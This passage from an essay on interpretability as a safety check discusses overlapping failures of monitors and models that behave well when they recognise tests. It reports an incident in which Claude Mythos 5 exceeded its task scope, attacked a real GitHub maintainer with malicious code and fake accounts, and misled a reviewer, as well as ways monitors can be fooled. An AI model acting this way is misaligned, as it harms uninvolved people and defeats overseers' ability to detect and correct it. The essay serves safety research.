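He still sees uses for partial explanations, such as comparing two training methods to see which leads to more deception. Suppose one method produces a model that deceives people in 4 percent of cases, and the other produces one that does so in 2 percent. A tool that catches half the deception would report 2 percent and 1 percent. Both figures are too low, but they rank the methods correctly. The comparison would be unreliable if one method made deception harder for the tool to detect.

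Barak also thinks that detecting dangerous uses of AI matters more than preventing them. Someone trying to get past a model's refusals has to succeed only once, whereas someone trying to avoid detection has to succeed every time. If a monitor catches only 10 percent of dangerous requests, and an attacker has to make 50 of them, the chance of escaping notice is:

0.9^50 = about 0.5 percent

This assumes the monitor has a separate 10 percent chance of catching each request. If it can't recognise this kind of attack at all, it will miss all 50.

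### Adding imperfect checks together

Many safety researchers, including Barak, favour "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards so that each may catch what the others miss. Suppose a developer has three checks, and each misses 10 percent of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent

Five such checks together would miss one dangerous case in 100,000, even though none of them is especially good and nobody has fully explained the model.

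But the checks may all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognises tests might behave well in every one of them. Suppose that a shared cause like this defeats all three checks in 5 percent of dangerous cases. If each check still misses 10 percent overall, it must miss about 5.3 percent of the remaining cases, and the share that gets past all three becomes:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053³) = about 5.01 percent

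That is 50 times as high as before. More checks with the same weakness would make almost no difference, because the total can never fall below 5 percent.

| Checks | Dangerous cases that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1 percent |
| Three checks with a shared weakness | 5.01 percent |
| Ten checks with the same shared weakness | 5.00 percent |
| Three with a shared weakness, plus an independent one that misses half of all cases | 2.5 percent |
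| Three with a shared weakness, plus an independent one that misses 10 percent | 0.5 percent |

If a developer's three existing checks share a weakness, adding a mediocre check without that weakness would help more than adding any number of excellent checks that share it. An interpretability tool that misses half of all dangerous cases could therefore be well worth using, provided it fails for different reasons than the existing checks do.

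To find the combined miss rate, developers have to run all the checks on the same dangerous models and count the cases that every check misses, because measuring each check separately doesn't show how much their failures overlap. Such counts are hard to find. AuditBench gives a hint that failures do overlap, since its tools did badly on average on the models that were hardest to audit.

### Do internal checks fail for different reasons?

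A model can pass a black-box test by giving good answers and writing innocent-looking reasoning. To pass an inspection of its activations too, it would have to avoid any internal pattern that the inspectors recognise as a warning sign. Amodei compares relying on a model's behaviour to detect deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists, which may produce informative answers but unreliable ones.

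Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are good evidence that studying a model's internals can reveal what behavioural tests miss. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them, so more tests of the same kind would have had the same weakness.

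Lindsey's team got round this with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can make one by recording activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one that suggests a test and one that suggests real use, and taking the difference. When the team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested while Claude took the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

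The researchers understood very little of the model as a whole, but they knew enough to correct a misleading result. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of tests, so the true rate may be higher than 8 percent. It may also be lower, since changing a model's activations can cause bad behaviour that would not otherwise occur. Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. The result also depended on the choice of vector, since several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave any worse.

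Other results are less encouraging. Linear probes raised false alarms in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, and internal tools produced small gains in Pando. Google DeepMind's team no longer thinks that methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones.

Internal and black-box checks can also share weaknesses. If the same language model labels a model's features and reads its transcripts, it may miss the same kind of danger in both. Researchers may have tuned both checks on planted goals that differ from ones that arise naturally. Neither check is likely to find a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

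Training can create a shared weakness as well. In Amodei's plan, developers would scan a model, correct it and scan it again. A commenter on Gao's essay pointed out that correcting a model based on internal warning signs rewards it for hiding them. A clean second scan could then mean either that the problem was gone or that the tool could no longer detect it. Developers could reduce this risk by reserving some of their tools for the final check.

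### Why did Mythos 5 attack a real developer?

A security incident in July 2026 shows what investigators might want from internal evidence. The UK AI Security Institute had given several models access to the real internet and asked them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these happened in nine of its 43 runs, and the model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company adds to its generally released models.

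XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there whose maintainer had no part in the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the code, and the institute found no real harm.

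In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the simulation. Investigators had to work out whether this was a genuine mistake or a convenient excuse.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute by replaying the incident with simulated tools, as they report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, software replaces a model's record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue the task in some runs and asked it about the maintainer in others.

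After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be between about 3 and 31 percent.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though human programmers who use Claude have such files too. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers identified was for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reasons towards the conclusion that lets it continue. However, the pattern is weaker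 evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was human, so arguments that the maintainer was human were less likely to be invalid.

This study used the model's behaviour and its written reasoning, which may not show everything the model considered. Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked about the maintainer, but it may not have considered the question during the attack. Across the models tested, 43 to 89 percent of runs with an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Activations could help because researchers can search them for the concept of a real person at steps where the model wrote nothing about it.

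Lindsey cites Anthropic's investigation of the incident as an example of the interpretability team's current work, and explains that the key question in such investigations is often what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Even clear internal evidence might not answer that question. If the concept of a real person was active during the attack, the model might have known that the maintainer was real, or it might have considered the possibility and rejected it. Researchers could try to distinguish these by changing the strength of the concept and seeing whether the model stopped attacking.

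Anthropic and the institute published their findings in October 2026 but did not settle why newer models attack less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but it wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test. Researchers could investigate this by subtracting the newer models' awareness of being tested, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, and then running the replays again.

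Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a danger for layered checks. In an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it. A false statement that the targets are simulated could mislead a person reading the transcript in the same way. A monitor that reads activations might avoid this weakness, but only if the activations represent something different from the model's written excuse.

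### Would anyone act on internal evidence?

Anyone can understand why using fake accounts to spread malicious code is wrong. Suppose instead that Mythos 5 had never attacked anybody, but an interpretability tool had reported that it intended to. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence would probably not persuade enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Even if the tool had strong scientific support, decision-makers would be reluctant to act on a warning whose basis they could not understand.

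This prediction is about people and could change as interpretability tools build a track record. Patients accept surgery based on an MRI partly because doctors have compared many scans with what surgeons later found. Interpretability researchers can make similar comparisons on models with planted goals, but rarely on models whose goals arose naturally.

Redwood Research still sees uses for internal evidence. It can help investigators find an input that makes a model do something plainly wrong, so that people can judge the behaviour for themselves. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment came close to this, producing misaligned actions that people could read, but the researchers had to alter the model's activations to get them. Investigators have to be careful, because with enough effort they could probably make any model look misaligned.

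Internal evidence can also support one interpretation of bad behaviour over another, as it might in the Mythos 5 case. And it can influence people who already trust the tools. For example, a company's safety staff might watch a suspicious model more closely even if they could not persuade the company to stop using it.

Developers could also agree in advance to act on particular warnings, as in Roger Grosse's sketch of a safety case. That would leave them less room to explain the warnings away.

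Behavioural evidence may become harder to obtain. Redwood Research considers an AI whose harmful actions are so complex that people cannot see what is wrong with them, even when someone explains it. Evidence from inside the model would then be needed most, just when there is the least behavioural evidence to support it. On this argument, such an AI could do serious harm without producing evidence that would convince the people in charge.

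### False confidence

People can also trust internal evidence too easily. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. A convincing account of one circuit may lead developers to trust a model whose other circuits nobody has examined.

Researchers can mislead themselves in the same way. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on reducing their reconstruction error, but later concluded that it had learned little from that measure about whether the autoencoders were useful. The team also describes a lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss real strategic deception. The team therefore recommends using an explanation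 to make a prediction about the model's behaviour that researchers can check without relying on interpretability.

The greatest danger comes when developers use a partial explanation to replace another safeguard. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that restrictions on what it can do would stop 95 percent of the resulting catastrophes. A clean result from an audit that catches 90 percent of hidden goals lowers the chance of a hidden goal to about 1.1 percent. If a hidden goal always led to a catastrophe unless the restrictions stopped it, the chance of a catastrophe would be:

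restrictions but no audit: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent

clean audit and restrictions: 0.011 × 0.05 = 0.055 percent

clean audit but no restrictions: 0.011 × 1 = 1.1 percent

The audit cuts the risk to about a ninth if developers keep the restrictions, but more than doubles it if they lift them because of the clean result.
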